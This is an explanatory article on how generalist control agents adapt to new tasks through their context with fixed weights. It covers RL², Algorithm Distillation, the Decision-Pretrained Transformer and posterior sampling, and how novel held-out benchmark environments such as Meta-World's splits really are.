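# How fast generalist control agents adapt to new environments without weight updates, and what that speed measures

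## What does it mean for an agent to adapt without changing its weights?

A generalist control agent is one trained network that chooses actions in many different games, simulated worlds or robot bodies. Gato, an early example from 2022, used a single network for Atari games, robotics and language, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). More recent systems cover a wider range. *OmniAct* (2026) describes one network that controls a huge variety of robot bodies. In simulation, the network succeeded in 63.0% of test runs with bodies it had not been trained on.

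Some generalist control agents can apply old skills in a new environment and also improve at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this improvement in-context adaptation. Adaptation speed is any measure of how little experience the agent needs to reach a given level of performance on the new task.

### Agents, rewards and weights

The terms "agent" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action, such as a push on a joystick. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened.

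*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with a racing game. The actions are steering, changing speed and braking. The agent sees the track as pixels, perhaps along with its speed and the time since the start. The reward is one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise, so a car that crashes on the last bend earns nothing.

A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it has observed into an action. In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network, and the weights are the many numbers inside it that determine which output follows from which input. Training adjusts these weights. Choosing an action takes one forward pass through the network, whereas changing the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which can require a lot of memory and computation (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*).

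An agent that adapts with fixed weights needs some other place to put what it learns. That place is the context: the observations, actions and rewards that the agent can still consult when it chooses its next action. In symbols,

a ~ π(· | o, C; θ)

which means that the policy π draws an action a from probabilities that depend on the current observation o, the context C and the weights θ. During a test θ stays the same and C grows. If the agent's behaviour improves, the improvement has to come through C.

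"Context" has a second meaning in the literature. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for the characteristics of the environment, such as how slippery a race track is. These characteristics are often what an agent has to find out.

### Tasks with something hidden

For example, a robot might stand at a kitchen counter with a jar and four lids in a row. The lids look identical to its camera, and only one of them fits. The lid that fits varies from kitchen to kitchen but never changes within a kitchen. The robot has time to try one lid before a person puts everything back in its place. It earns a reward of 1 if the jar closes and 0 if it does not.

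This task is partially observable because the observation lacks something that matters, which the robot can discover only by acting. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) set harder puzzles of the same kind for AdA, an agent trained with rewards in a large simulated world. In some puzzles, AdA had to find out which objects combine usefully, and a wrong pairing could lead to a dead end.

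*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) points out that adapting to any new task can be treated as a problem in which the task's identity, meaning its rules and rewards, is hidden. The agent sees the state of the world, its own last action and the reward that followed, and it has to work out which task it is in from a series of these observations.

Even when an agent can observe everything it needs for a task, limited training can leave it as uncertain as if something were hidden. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A hand-drawn map shows exactly where they are, but a robot that has trained on only a few maps will misread some new ones. Looking through the windows of each enclosure finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo,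 so the robot does better to look if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly.

In an experiment close to the problem of the lids, the same researchers showed an agent a photograph of a piece of clothing and had it name the item. After a wrong answer, the agent saw the same photograph and tried again. An agent trained with a standard method kept repeating its wrong answer when it misjudged a new photograph. On the training photographs, the best policy is to answer correctly the first time, so training had not taught the agent what to do after a mistake. A second agent ruled out each failed answer and tried its next best guess. It scored higher on new photographs, although the two agents had performed equally well on the training set.

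### Trials, episodes and held-out environments

A trial is one attempt at a task, from its starting state to its end. An episode is several consecutive trials on the same task. The agent keeps its memory between trials, and the tester wipes it when the episode ends. In the kitchen, one attempt at the jar is a trial, and four attempts in a row make an episode.

Some of the original papers use "trial" and "episode" the other way round. In *RL²*, an early and influential work on agents that learn through memory, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) call a single attempt an "episode" and the whole series a "trial". Beck and colleagues do the same, and also call the series a "lifetime". The Adaptive Agents Team deliberately reversed the convention so that "trial" would match its use in research on human behaviour, according to a footnote in their paper. The difference can spoil a comparison, because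 two trials for AdA are two attempts at one task, while two trials in *RL²* are two separate tasks, with the agent's memory cleared in between.

A held-out environment is a task or world that developers kept out of the agent's training. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that much of the field tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. The resulting policies did badly when the environment changed even slightly, and often failed when the only change was to the random seed that sets the starting conditions.

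### Three ways to succeed in a new kitchen

A robot that closes a jar may have been good at the task from the start, may have learned it using only its memory, or may have had extra training. People often use "adaptation" for all three without distinguishing them.

Zero-shot performance is success with no earlier experience of the task. Suppose the lids differ in width, and the robot learned in other kitchens to match a lid to a jar by eye. It picks the right lid on the first trial and has nothing left to learn. The usual measure, the zero-shot score, is the score on the first trial of a held-out task. This score can already include some learning, because a trial for AdA lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, which may leave time to try something, fail and try something else.

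In-context adaptation appears when the lids look alike again and the robot has to use its memory. On the first trial, it succeeds by luck in a quarter of kitchens. On the second, it repeats the lid that worked in those kitchens, and in the others it picks one of the three untried lids and succeeds a third of the time. Its overall success rate is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 50%. The same reasoning gives 75% on the third trial and 100% on the fourth. A plot of these scores against the number of trials is an adaptation curve.

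Fine-tuning is further training, in which engineers collect records of attempts in this kitchen and use them to adjust the network's weights, θ. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of adaptation in changing environments, Run and Ding (2026) compare fine-tuning with in-context adaptation and write the fine-tuning update as θ′ = θ − α∇L. Here L measures the network's error on the new records, ∇L is the direction in weight space that increases the error fastest, and α sets the size of the training step in the opposite direction. After fine-tuning, the robot immediately reaches for the second lid from the left, even with an empty memory.

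The table gives the expected success rate, averaged over many kitchens. The last column gives the rate for one more trial in the same kitchen after someone wipes the robot's memory.

| Robot | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | After a memory wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random, no memory | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Matches lids by eye (widths differ) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
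| Remembers and eliminates | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on this kitchen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clearing a robot's memory reveals in-context adaptation, because the gain disappears with the context. It doesn't distinguish the robot that matches lids by width from the fine-tuned one. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what the robots were trained on or try both in another kitchen, where matching by width still works but reaching for the second lid from the left works a quarter of the time.

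GEN-1.5, a robot model that the company Generalist AI presented in August 2026, can adapt through its context or through its weights. In the first case, it receives one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its context and then attempts the task. Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, reported an average success rate of 59% over ten manipulation tasks with the weights unchanged. Ten steps of training on five minutes of data per task raised that to 83%. The training changed the weights by less than 0.15%, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, but it was still fine-tuning. The 59% is little evidence of how well the model learns by trial and error, because somebody had shown the robot what to do. An agent that begins with an empty context, called a cold start, has to gather all its information itself.

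An agent also may not use the information in its context. Run and Ding propose a test: give the policy the same observation with different contexts, and see whether its actions change in the direction that each context implies. For example, an agent might see the same view of the four lids after different attempts. If the leftmost lid has just failed to close the jar, an agent that adapts avoids it. If that lid has just closed the jar, the agent picks it up again. To count as adaptation, the new action must also serve the task better.

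Memory and training have different effects and can be combined. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared them in agents built on a language model. Each agent met a stream of related tasks in one setting, such as a single code library or database, and was scored on each task before it had any experience of that task. Average success was 28.8% with no adaptation. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised it to 49.4% under the best of four rules for what to keep. Reinforcement learning on the weights alone reached 37.0%, and the best combination of the two methods reached 51.6%. These gains came from earlier, related tasks, whereas the robot in the kitchen repeats one task, but the distinction between context and weights is the same.

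Those agents also behaved differently. In a simulated suite of apps, agents that could consult their earlier attempts almost stopped looking up the documentation, and their success rate rose. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any exploratory queries. Remembering what had worked before led them to skip some useful steps as well as useless ones.

### Why measure the speed

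People can learn what a language model can do by asking it questions, but they can't question a typical control agent, which takes in pixels or joint angles and outputs button presses or motor commands. Its scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of broad competence, because a network can earn them by memorising those tasks. Testing it on unfamiliar tasks is one of the few ways to tell whether it is broadly competent.

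Zero-shot scores show only part of an agent's ability to adapt. The Adaptive Agents Team argues that any agent with limited reasoning will meet tasks that it cannot do at first sight but could master quickly from feedback. Choosing among the four identical lids is such a task: no amount of earlier training reveals which of them fits in a kitchen the robot has never entered. Slow learning also has practical drawbacks. Duan and colleagues noted in 2016 that the leading agents needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, compared with two hours for a human player. Beck and colleagues observe that the random movements of early training could be dangerous in a real kitchen.

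A bolder claim is that faster adaptation means more general competence. The Adaptive Agents Team treats the ability to adapt within minutes as a defining feature of human intelligence and a milestone toward general intelligence. Some researchers go further and define intelligence as learning efficiency. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that a general agent needs both a good policy and a way to revise its internal state in each new environment. It recommends that developers train for the reward an agent earns after a set number of adaptation steps, averaged over many environments.

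An agent that adapts quickly may not be broadly capable. Beck and colleagues warn that training an agent to learn quickly fits its way of learning to the training tasks, and may leave it less able to cope with others. A robot trained on a million kitchens with four lids each would never need more than four trials to find the right lid, but might be unable to open a childproof cap. *OmniAct* also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI whose abilities extend far beyond moving robots. On the tasks that both attempted with unfamiliar bodies, it succeeded 41.1% of the time, against 64.7% for the specialised policy with the same number of steps. It kept retrying with different solutions, but even with twice as many steps it was still 9.9 percentage points behind. The model with the wider range of abilities was therefore slower to succeed in a new body, although success within a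 step limit is a cruder measure than an adaptation curve.

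## How can a network with fixed weights learn a new task while acting?

An agent's weights stay fixed during the test, but training has already shaped how the network uses its context. Developers can train a network to try something, observe the result and act differently on the next trial. Some use rewards for this training, and others use recordings of other agents. Another method lets the agent look up stored demonstrations while it acts. The choice of method affects how fast the agent adapts and which tasks it can adapt to.

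### Memory and prior knowledge

Suppose an agent has six pairs of objects, only one of which combines into a useful tool, and it tests one pair per trial. If it forgets its failures, it picks at random and has a 1/6 chance of success each time, so it needs 6 tries on average. If it remembers them, it never retests a failed pair. The correct pair is then equally likely to come up on any try from the first to the sixth, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6, or 3.5 tries.

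Knowledge from training can reduce this further. If only metal objects combined during training, and two of the six pairs are metal, the agent tries those two first. When one of them is correct, the agent needs 1.5 tries on average. When the correct pair is wooden, the first two tries fail, and the agent averages 4.5 tries in total if it then tries the four wooden pairs without repeating any. If training has left it unable to try anything but metal, it never finds a wooden pair.

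| Agent | Average tries if the correct pair is metal | Average tries if the correct pair is wooden |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets its failures | 6 | 6 |
| Remembers its failures, no preference | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Remembers its failures, tries metal first | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The preference for metal lowers the average number of tries only if metal pairs are correct in more than a third of the tests. At a third, which is the rate when all six pairs are equally likely, the agent averages 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.5 tries, the same as an agent with no preference. A score of 1.5 tries therefore reflects both the agent's memory and how well its training matched the test.

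### Training with rewards over several trials

In meta-reinforcement learning, developers use reward to train a network on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. *RL²* (Duan et al., 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2016) introduced very similar versions with modern neural networks.

Both used a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. The hidden state is the agent's compressed memory of what has happened so far. In RL², the network takes in the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag marking the end of a trial. It then updates the hidden state and outputs a probability for each possible action.

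Training begins with a task drawn at random and a blank hidden state. The agent makes n attempts at the task and keeps its hidden state from one trial to the next. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward from all n trials, and the process starts again with another task and a blank memory. Leaving aside a small discount on later rewards, the objective is

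J(θ) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

where Rᵢ is the reward from trial i and E is the average over training tasks and over chance events within them. Hoppmann and Scholz describe this as slow learning combined with fast learning: the weights change only after a whole series of trials, while the hidden state changes at every step. During a test the slow part stops and the fast part carries on.

Because the objective adds up the reward from every trial, an agent can get more reward overall by gathering information early. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a bandit problem, in which an agent has to find out which of several levers, or "arms", gives the most reward. Each episode had eleven arms and five pulls, and each pull counted as a trial. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed which arm gave 5. For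 example, a reward of 0.2 meant it was the second arm.

An agent with a single pull should avoid the eleventh arm, which pays 0.55 on average, because a random choice among the others pays 1.4. With five pulls, it should start with the eleventh arm, which reveals which of the others pays 5. The expected total is then 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the other arms in turn until one pays 5. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the arm that paid 5. If the researchers had wiped its memory after every pull, it could not have used what the eleventh arm revealed, and training would have favoured choosing among the other arms.

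The agent also has to see its rewards. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input in simpler two-armed problems, performance fell to chance.

The learning procedure inside the network can differ from the algorithm that trained it. In one experiment, the odds of reward from two bandit arms changed during an episode, sometimes slowly and sometimes rapidly. The agent gave more weight to recent results when the odds were changing rapidly, though nobody had programmed it to do so, and it lost less reward than three standard methods.

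### Limits of training with rewards

Duan and colleagues tested RL² in small mazes with a hidden target. On new mazes, the average successful route took 52.4 steps on the first trial and 39.1 on the second, so the agent was using what it had seen. But it had trained with only two trials per maze, and when the researchers allowed five, the routes became slightly longer, at 42.6 steps on the third trial and 43.9 on the fifth. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

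Duan and colleagues also compared RL² with the Gittins index, a mathematical method for balancing exploration against immediate reward in bandit problems. With 50 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 6.8, compared with 6.5 for the Gittins method. With 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method, and it performed as well as the method itself. So the network was capable of the better strategy, but training by reward had not found it. This fits the claim in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) that such a network approximates the best possible learner only if it is expressive enough and training finds the best weights.

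It can be hard to train a network to learn even a very simple task while acting. Wang and colleagues adapted a classic experiment in which a monkey repeatedly chooses between two objects, only one of which hides food. Their agent chose between two photographs it had never seen in training. After one choice, it had learned which photograph carried the reward, and it picked that one on every later trial. But only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the best settings the researchers found.

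As with the six pairs, performance here depends on how well the training problems match the test problems. In some of Wang and colleagues' two-armed problems, the arms were linked: their chances of a reward always added up to 100%, so a result on either arm was informative about both. Agents trained on linked arms came close to the Gittins method on new problems of the same type. They did worse on unrelated arms than agents trained on unrelated arms, and the reverse was true on linked arms.

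Moeini and colleagues point out that early agents of this kind performed well only on tasks similar to those in training. One possible explanation they discuss is that the network identifies the training task most like the new one and acts as if it were in that task. Later agents, including AdA, were trained by reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks and have handled less familiar ones, but Moeini and colleagues consider the reason for the improvement an open question.

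### Copying another algorithm as it learns

RL² requires the network to practise in every training task. Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trains the network on recordings instead. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved the entire learning history for each one, from the first poor attempts to mastery.

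They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict every action in these histories from what came before it. Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

where aₜ is the action that the original algorithm took at step t, oₜ is the observation at that step and hₜ₋₁ is the history up to then. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the action that actually followed.

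The original algorithm keeps improving, so the next action in a recorded history tends to come from a slightly better policy than the actions before it. To predict that action accurately, the network has to infer how good the recent behaviour was and produce something slightly better. In a test, the context starts empty and fills with the network's own attempts. The network continues this history as it continued the recordings, by producing slightly better behaviour, which is then added to the context.

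The researchers checked this explanation by training a second network only on recordings of experts, much as Gato's developers trained Gato. They then gave both networks a policy's earlier attempts as context. The network trained on experts improved slightly and then levelled off, while the one trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. To learn a near-optimal procedure, the network also needed a context long enough to show progress, which meant seeing at least two to four trials at once.

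A network trained with Algorithm Distillation can adapt faster than the algorithm it copies. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth trial from each learning history, so the improvement from one recorded trial to the next was larger, and the network learned to improve in larger steps. Moeini and colleagues report that, in later work, the rate of improvement in the training histories directly influenced how quickly the agent improved in tests. Developers therefore partly determine an agent's adaptation speed when they prepare its training data.

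An agent trained to copy a general-purpose learner may also rely less on patterns in its training tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on ten-armed bandits in which the rewards were usually on odd-numbered arms, then tested them with the rewards usually on even-numbered ones. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, while RL² did much worse than it had on familiar problems. This is probably because RL² got more reward in training by favouring odd arms, whereas the copied algorithm had no built-in preference for any arm.

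### Predicting the best action

A network can also learn from experience that shows no progress at all. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, presented the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. Each training example contains a set of experience D from one task, a situation s in that task and the best action a* in that situation. The experience can come from random behaviour. The network learns to predict a* by minimising

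−Σⱼ log P(a* | s, Dⱼ; θ)

where Dⱼ is the first j steps of the experience. The sum covers every length, so the network practises with very little experience as well as with a lot.

The main drawback is that someone has to label each training example with the best action. The labels don't have to be perfect, since Lee and colleagues found that performance dropped only slightly when another trained agent supplied them.

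During testing, the DPT can receive recorded experience and choose the action it predicts is most likely to be best. In one experiment, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a room, using records of random wandering that had earned an average reward of 1.1. The DPT earned 61.5, with goals it had not met in training. When a record included the goal, the agent went straight to it.

The DPT can also start with an empty context. It then samples each action from the probabilities it predicts and adds the result to the context. In bandit problems with five arms, it explored about as well as methods designed to explore, although its training never rewarded exploration.

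### Posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues explain this behaviour through posterior sampling, a method for acting under uncertainty. The method starts with a prior, the probability of each possible version of the task before any experience. With six equally likely pairs, the prior is 1/6 for each. The agent uses experience to update these probabilities, which are then called the posterior. It draws one version of the task at random according to the posterior, acts as though that version were true, and updates the probabilities again with the result.

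If the correct pair always works, a pair's probability drops to zero once it fails, and posterior sampling needs 3.5 tries on average. If the correct pair works only 80% of the time, a failure might be bad luck, so the failed pair keeps a probability of 1/26 (about 4%) and each of the others rises to 5/26 (about 19%). The agent will usually try something else next, but it may come back to the failed pair later. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate on the correct pair and the agent explores less.

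In bandit problems, posterior sampling is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who described it in 1933. In larger tasks, the posterior is hard to compute because there may be too many possible worlds to track.

A DPT avoids this computation. Its loss is lowest when the probability it gives to each action equals the probability that the action is best, given the experience so far. Drawing an action from those probabilities has the same effect as drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for it. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes forming the posterior and drawing a task as implicit, meaning that both happen inside the network, which outputs only the action.

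Lee and colleagues proved that a DPT and a posterior sampler choose actions with the same probabilities if the network fits its training distribution exactly and whoever collected the training experience chose actions using only what they had observed. For tasks with more than one step, the proof also requires a modified DPT that accounts for the actions it has already chosen in the current trial. Otherwise it could act on a new guess at every step, heading towards one possible goal and then turning back towards another. The version in their experiments left out this modification as an approximation.

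The proof leads to a guarantee on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with acting perfectly from the start. For tasks with a limited number of states and actions, the upper limit on expected regret grows in proportion to C, the largest ratio, over all tasks, of a task's probability in the test to its probability in training. If a certain pair is correct in 1% of training tasks and 20% of test tasks, C is at least 20. If the pair was never correct in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee no longer applies, though an agent might still succeed.

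Posterior sampling is not always the fastest way to learn. In the problem with eleven arms, Thompson sampling never pulls the informative arm, because that arm is certain not to give the highest reward. It searches the other ten instead, even with a correct prior. A perfect DPT would have the same weakness, but the agent that Wang and colleagues trained by reward learned to pull the informative arm, giving up immediate reward for the information.

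In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a larger scale, training a DPT on 209 tasks in ten domains. They still describe what the model does as posterior sampling.

### Looking up demonstrations

An agent may not need to work out the task if it has records of an expert doing it. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple agent called "Retrieve and Play", which has no trained policy. It searches a few demonstrations from the new environment for the situation closest to its current one and repeats the action the expert took there.

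REGENT adds a transformer, which receives the 19 closest situations along with the expert's actions and the rewards that preceded them. It learns to combine such examples into an action by training in other environments. The agent blends the copied action with the transformer's prediction, giving the copied action a weight of e^(−10d), where d is the distance to the closest match on a scale from 0 to 1. For an exact match the weight is 1, so the agent copies the expert. At a distance of 0.1 the weight is about 0.37, and at 0.5 it is below 0.01, so the action comes almost entirely from the transformer.

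This can make an agent effective from its first trial but, as with GEN-1.5, it relies on exploration done by someone else. Stored experience can also go out of date. Run and Ding warn that if the rules or rewards change, an old record may still look relevant but lead the agent to the wrong action.

### Do these networks really sample from a posterior?

The proof for the DPT assumes a perfect fit to the training distribution, which no real network achieves. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts. They derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet in these problems and checked whether the networks violated them.

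One condition, sufficient-statistic invariance, is that the agent's choices depend only on the task-relevant information in its experience. In a simple bandit problem, that information is how many times the agent has pulled each arm and the total reward from each, so the order of the pulls should not matter. The researchers sorted the same results from lowest reward to highest and checked whether the network's action probabilities changed. In another test, they replaced the individual rewards with different ones that kept each arm's total the same.

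The other condition is the martingale property, which means that an agent should not expect its own probabilities to move in a particular direction. Suppose an agent gives each of six pairs a probability of 1/6 and is about to test pair B. If B works, which has a probability of 1/6, the probability of pair A falls to zero. If B fails, the probability of A rises to 1/5. The average probability of A after the test is 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6, the same as before. To check this property, Chen and colleagues had the networks generate thousands of imaginary continuations of their experience and compared the average action probabilities afterwards with those at the start.

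A standard DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so it cannot generate such continuations. The researchers built two variants that predict both. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in recorded experience from Thompson sampling.

The tests used three types of bandit problem. Gaussian bandits had five arms with rewards that followed a bell curve, and Bernoulli bandits had five arms with rewards of either 0 or 1. Linear bandits had ten arms whose average rewards all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so each arm gave information about the others. All three networks failed every test of the first condition. DPT′ also failed every test of the martingale property, and GDPT failed all but two.

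The failures occurred even where the networks made good decisions. In the Gaussian problems, GDPT lost almost exactly as much reward as Thompson sampling. Sensitivity to order did not fully explain the failures. When the researchers rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect them, both still responded to the replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

These results rule out exact posterior sampling in the networks tested, but they don't show how far off the networks were, because with 5,000 samples per test even a small systematic error counts as a failure. Sorted results also look very different from the experience the networks had trained on, and the replacement rewards were more spread out than real ones. The martingale tests avoid that problem, since the networks generate the continuations themselves. GDPT gives stronger evidence than DPT′, which learns to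 predict the best arm's reward. That prediction is likely to be too optimistic for an arm that may not be the best, so even a perfectly trained DPT′ could fail.

The networks were also small, with four layers each, and larger ones might come closer to the ideal. But an agent that adapts as fast as Thompson sampling does not necessarily weigh evidence in the same way. Two agents with the same adaptation curve may respond differently when they receive the same experience in a different order.

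## How new is a held-out environment?

An agent adapts faster when a test resembles its training, so adaptation speed is hard to interpret unless we know how much of the test was new. A held-out environment may differ from the training environments only in having slightly stronger gravity, or it may have unfamiliar objects, goals and controls.

### A ladder of novelty

The table orders held-out environments roughly by how much changes between training and test.

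| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a physical parameter | A simulated walker under 10% stronger gravity | Body, goal and surroundings |
| The goal position | A robot arm reaching for a new hidden point | Arm, table and type of task |
| The layout | A new level of a familiar video game | Rules and controls |
| The combination of known rules | A late level of a puzzle game that needs rules from several earlier levels | The individual rules |
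| The task, within a known family | Locking a door after training on 45 other tasks with the same arm | Arm, observations and controls |
| The family, with different observations and controls | Two robot hands passing an object, with a set of sensors and controls absent from training | Little except the laws of physics |

**Physical parameters.** Polubarov and colleagues tested their agent on simulated bodies after changing gravity by 10% in either direction and making the air thicker. Success shows that the policy tolerates the change, but the agent may not have adapted, because one careful way of walking might work under every gravity in the test. Some developers seek such a policy through domain randomisation. They vary physical parameters during training so that the policy works well on average, without the agent ever finding out which version it is in, as *Contextual Intelligence The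 Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* explains. A value outside the training range is a stricter test than one between two training values. Polubarov and colleagues ran this stricter test in a simulation of industrial equipment, training on settings from 0 to 75 and testing on 80 to 100.

Some held-out environments differ from the training environments only in the position of the goal. If the agent cannot see the goal, it has to search for it and remember where it was. Scores that rise over several trials are then good evidence of in-context adaptation, but only of a narrow kind, since the agent makes much the same movements for every goal.

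**Layouts.** A new maze has a different layout but the same rules, so walls still block the way and coins still earn points. An agent that succeeds in it has not simply memorised routes. But if the agent can see the whole maze, it may succeed on its first attempt without having to remember anything. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on all 16 games in Procgen, a collection with computer-generated levels, and gave it two attempts at each unseen level. The agent scored higher on the second attempt, particularly in games that hid part of the level.

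**Combinations of rules.** ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Successive levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles (*Schema*, 2026). For example, one level might teach that blocks slide until they hit something, and another that a certain tile changes their colour. A later level might require the player to slide a block across the tile. An agent that solves it has learned both rules well enough to use them together. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have misunderstood a rule or may have understood both and planned badly.

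An agent that learns to lock a door in a held-out task may have worked out an unfamiliar goal and combined old skills to reach it. Or it may have treated the lock like a handle or button from training and succeeded because the movement was similar.

**Families.** Many agents cannot attempt a task from a new family. Polubarov and colleagues held out a task in which one simulated hand passes an object to the other. Their network has separate input and output layers for each format of observations and actions, and none fitted this task. They recorded a score of 0, the level of random behaviour, although the agent never ran. The score therefore does not measure how fast the agent learns. Success on a new family would be the strongest evidence of broad learning ability, if the agent had not met the same problem in another form.

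The order is only approximate. Adapting to gravity ten times stronger could take more learning than adapting to a new task that resembles an old one. The word "task" is also ambiguous. Grigsby and colleagues point out that two levels of one video game count as different tasks under most formal definitions, although few people outside the field would say so. They call the levels "variants" and keep "task" for something like a separate game. By their account, most meta-reinforcement learning research studies variants, so the "new tasks" in a paper on adaptation may be new goals or layouts.

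### Meta-World: new goals and new tasks

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) introduced it because most tests at the time varied only one or two numbers, such as the direction in which a robot should run. They argued that an agent trained on such variations was very unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if it had never encountered one.

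The benchmark has several splits, or ways of dividing tasks between training and testing. The ML1 split uses a single task, such as pushing an object to a goal. The agent trains on 50 random arrangements of the object and goal, and is tested on 50 others. The simulator replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros, so the agent has to find the goal by trial and error. If the agent could see the coordinates, it could go straight to the goal, and the test would measure only zero-shot performance.

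Agents do very well on ML1. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) lists success rates for RL² of 100% at reaching, 96.5% at pushing and 98.5% at picking up and placing an object.

The ML45 split has 45 training tasks and five new ones: bin picking, box closing, door locking, door unlocking and hand insertion. The agent receives no label that identifies the task. Yu and colleagues chose training tasks that were somewhat similar to the new tasks. They also varied the positions of objects so that an agent could not memorise, for example, that anything in a certain spot is a door. RL² reached a success rate of 70% on the training tasks and 33.3% on the new ones. MAML reached 39.9% on the new tasks, but it adjusts its weights during the test, so that result is not in-context adaptation.

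Even a well-known split is easy to misuse. To measure how an agent adapts to a hidden goal over several trials, the tester has to keep the goal in the same place across those trials. Polubarov and colleagues report that the goal position varied in both the training data and the evaluation of three earlier generalist agents, JAT, REGENT and the first Vintix. REGENT and Vintix inherited this practice from JAT.

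If the goal moves after every trial, remembering its last position doesn't help, so the scores don't measure whether the agent remembers it. The training data also covers many more goal positions, so a test position is more likely to be close to one seen in training. Polubarov and colleagues kept each goal fixed, and say their agent therefore saw orders of magnitude fewer goal positions in training. The earlier scores still measure how well those agents perform a familiar task with varied goals, but they are not ML1 scores.

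### Is ML45 too hard to be informative?

A low score on ML45 could mean that an agent is a slow learner, or that no agent could learn enough from 45 tasks. Polubarov and colleagues favour the second explanation for their own moderate results. They cite arguments by Anand and colleagues and by Grigsby and colleagues that adapting to the five new tasks is unrealistic without additional information.

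Grigsby and colleagues do make this claim, and their description of the benchmark suggests a reason for it. An agent can often identify its training task from its first view of the objects on the table, so training gives it plenty of practice at finding hidden goals but very little at working out what kind of task it is facing. It has to work this out when it first encounters a door lock, and a demonstration could supply the missing information.

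The study by Anand and colleagues is weaker support. Their agent, which plans using a learned model of its environment, succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at the training tasks but only 17.7% of attempts at the new ones without further training. They suggested several causes, including the difficulty of discovering what earns a reward and a memory of only 15 frames. They did not conclude that adaptation was impossible, and results from an agent with such a short memory could hardly have shown that it was. After further training on the new tasks, the success rate rose to 76.7%, so the agent could perform them.

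Yu and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that ML45 was difficult but solvable, because RL² and MAML had partial success. "Cannot be adapted to" is therefore too strong. A low score is weak evidence that an agent adapts slowly in general, because 45 tasks may have taught it little about learning new ones. A high score from a cold start would be impressive.

In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that MAML performed about equally well with 10, 25 or 45 training tasks, so adding a few dozen tasks may not be enough. They also noted the large gap in difficulty between ML1 and ML45 and recommended new benchmarks between the two, with a wider range of tasks.

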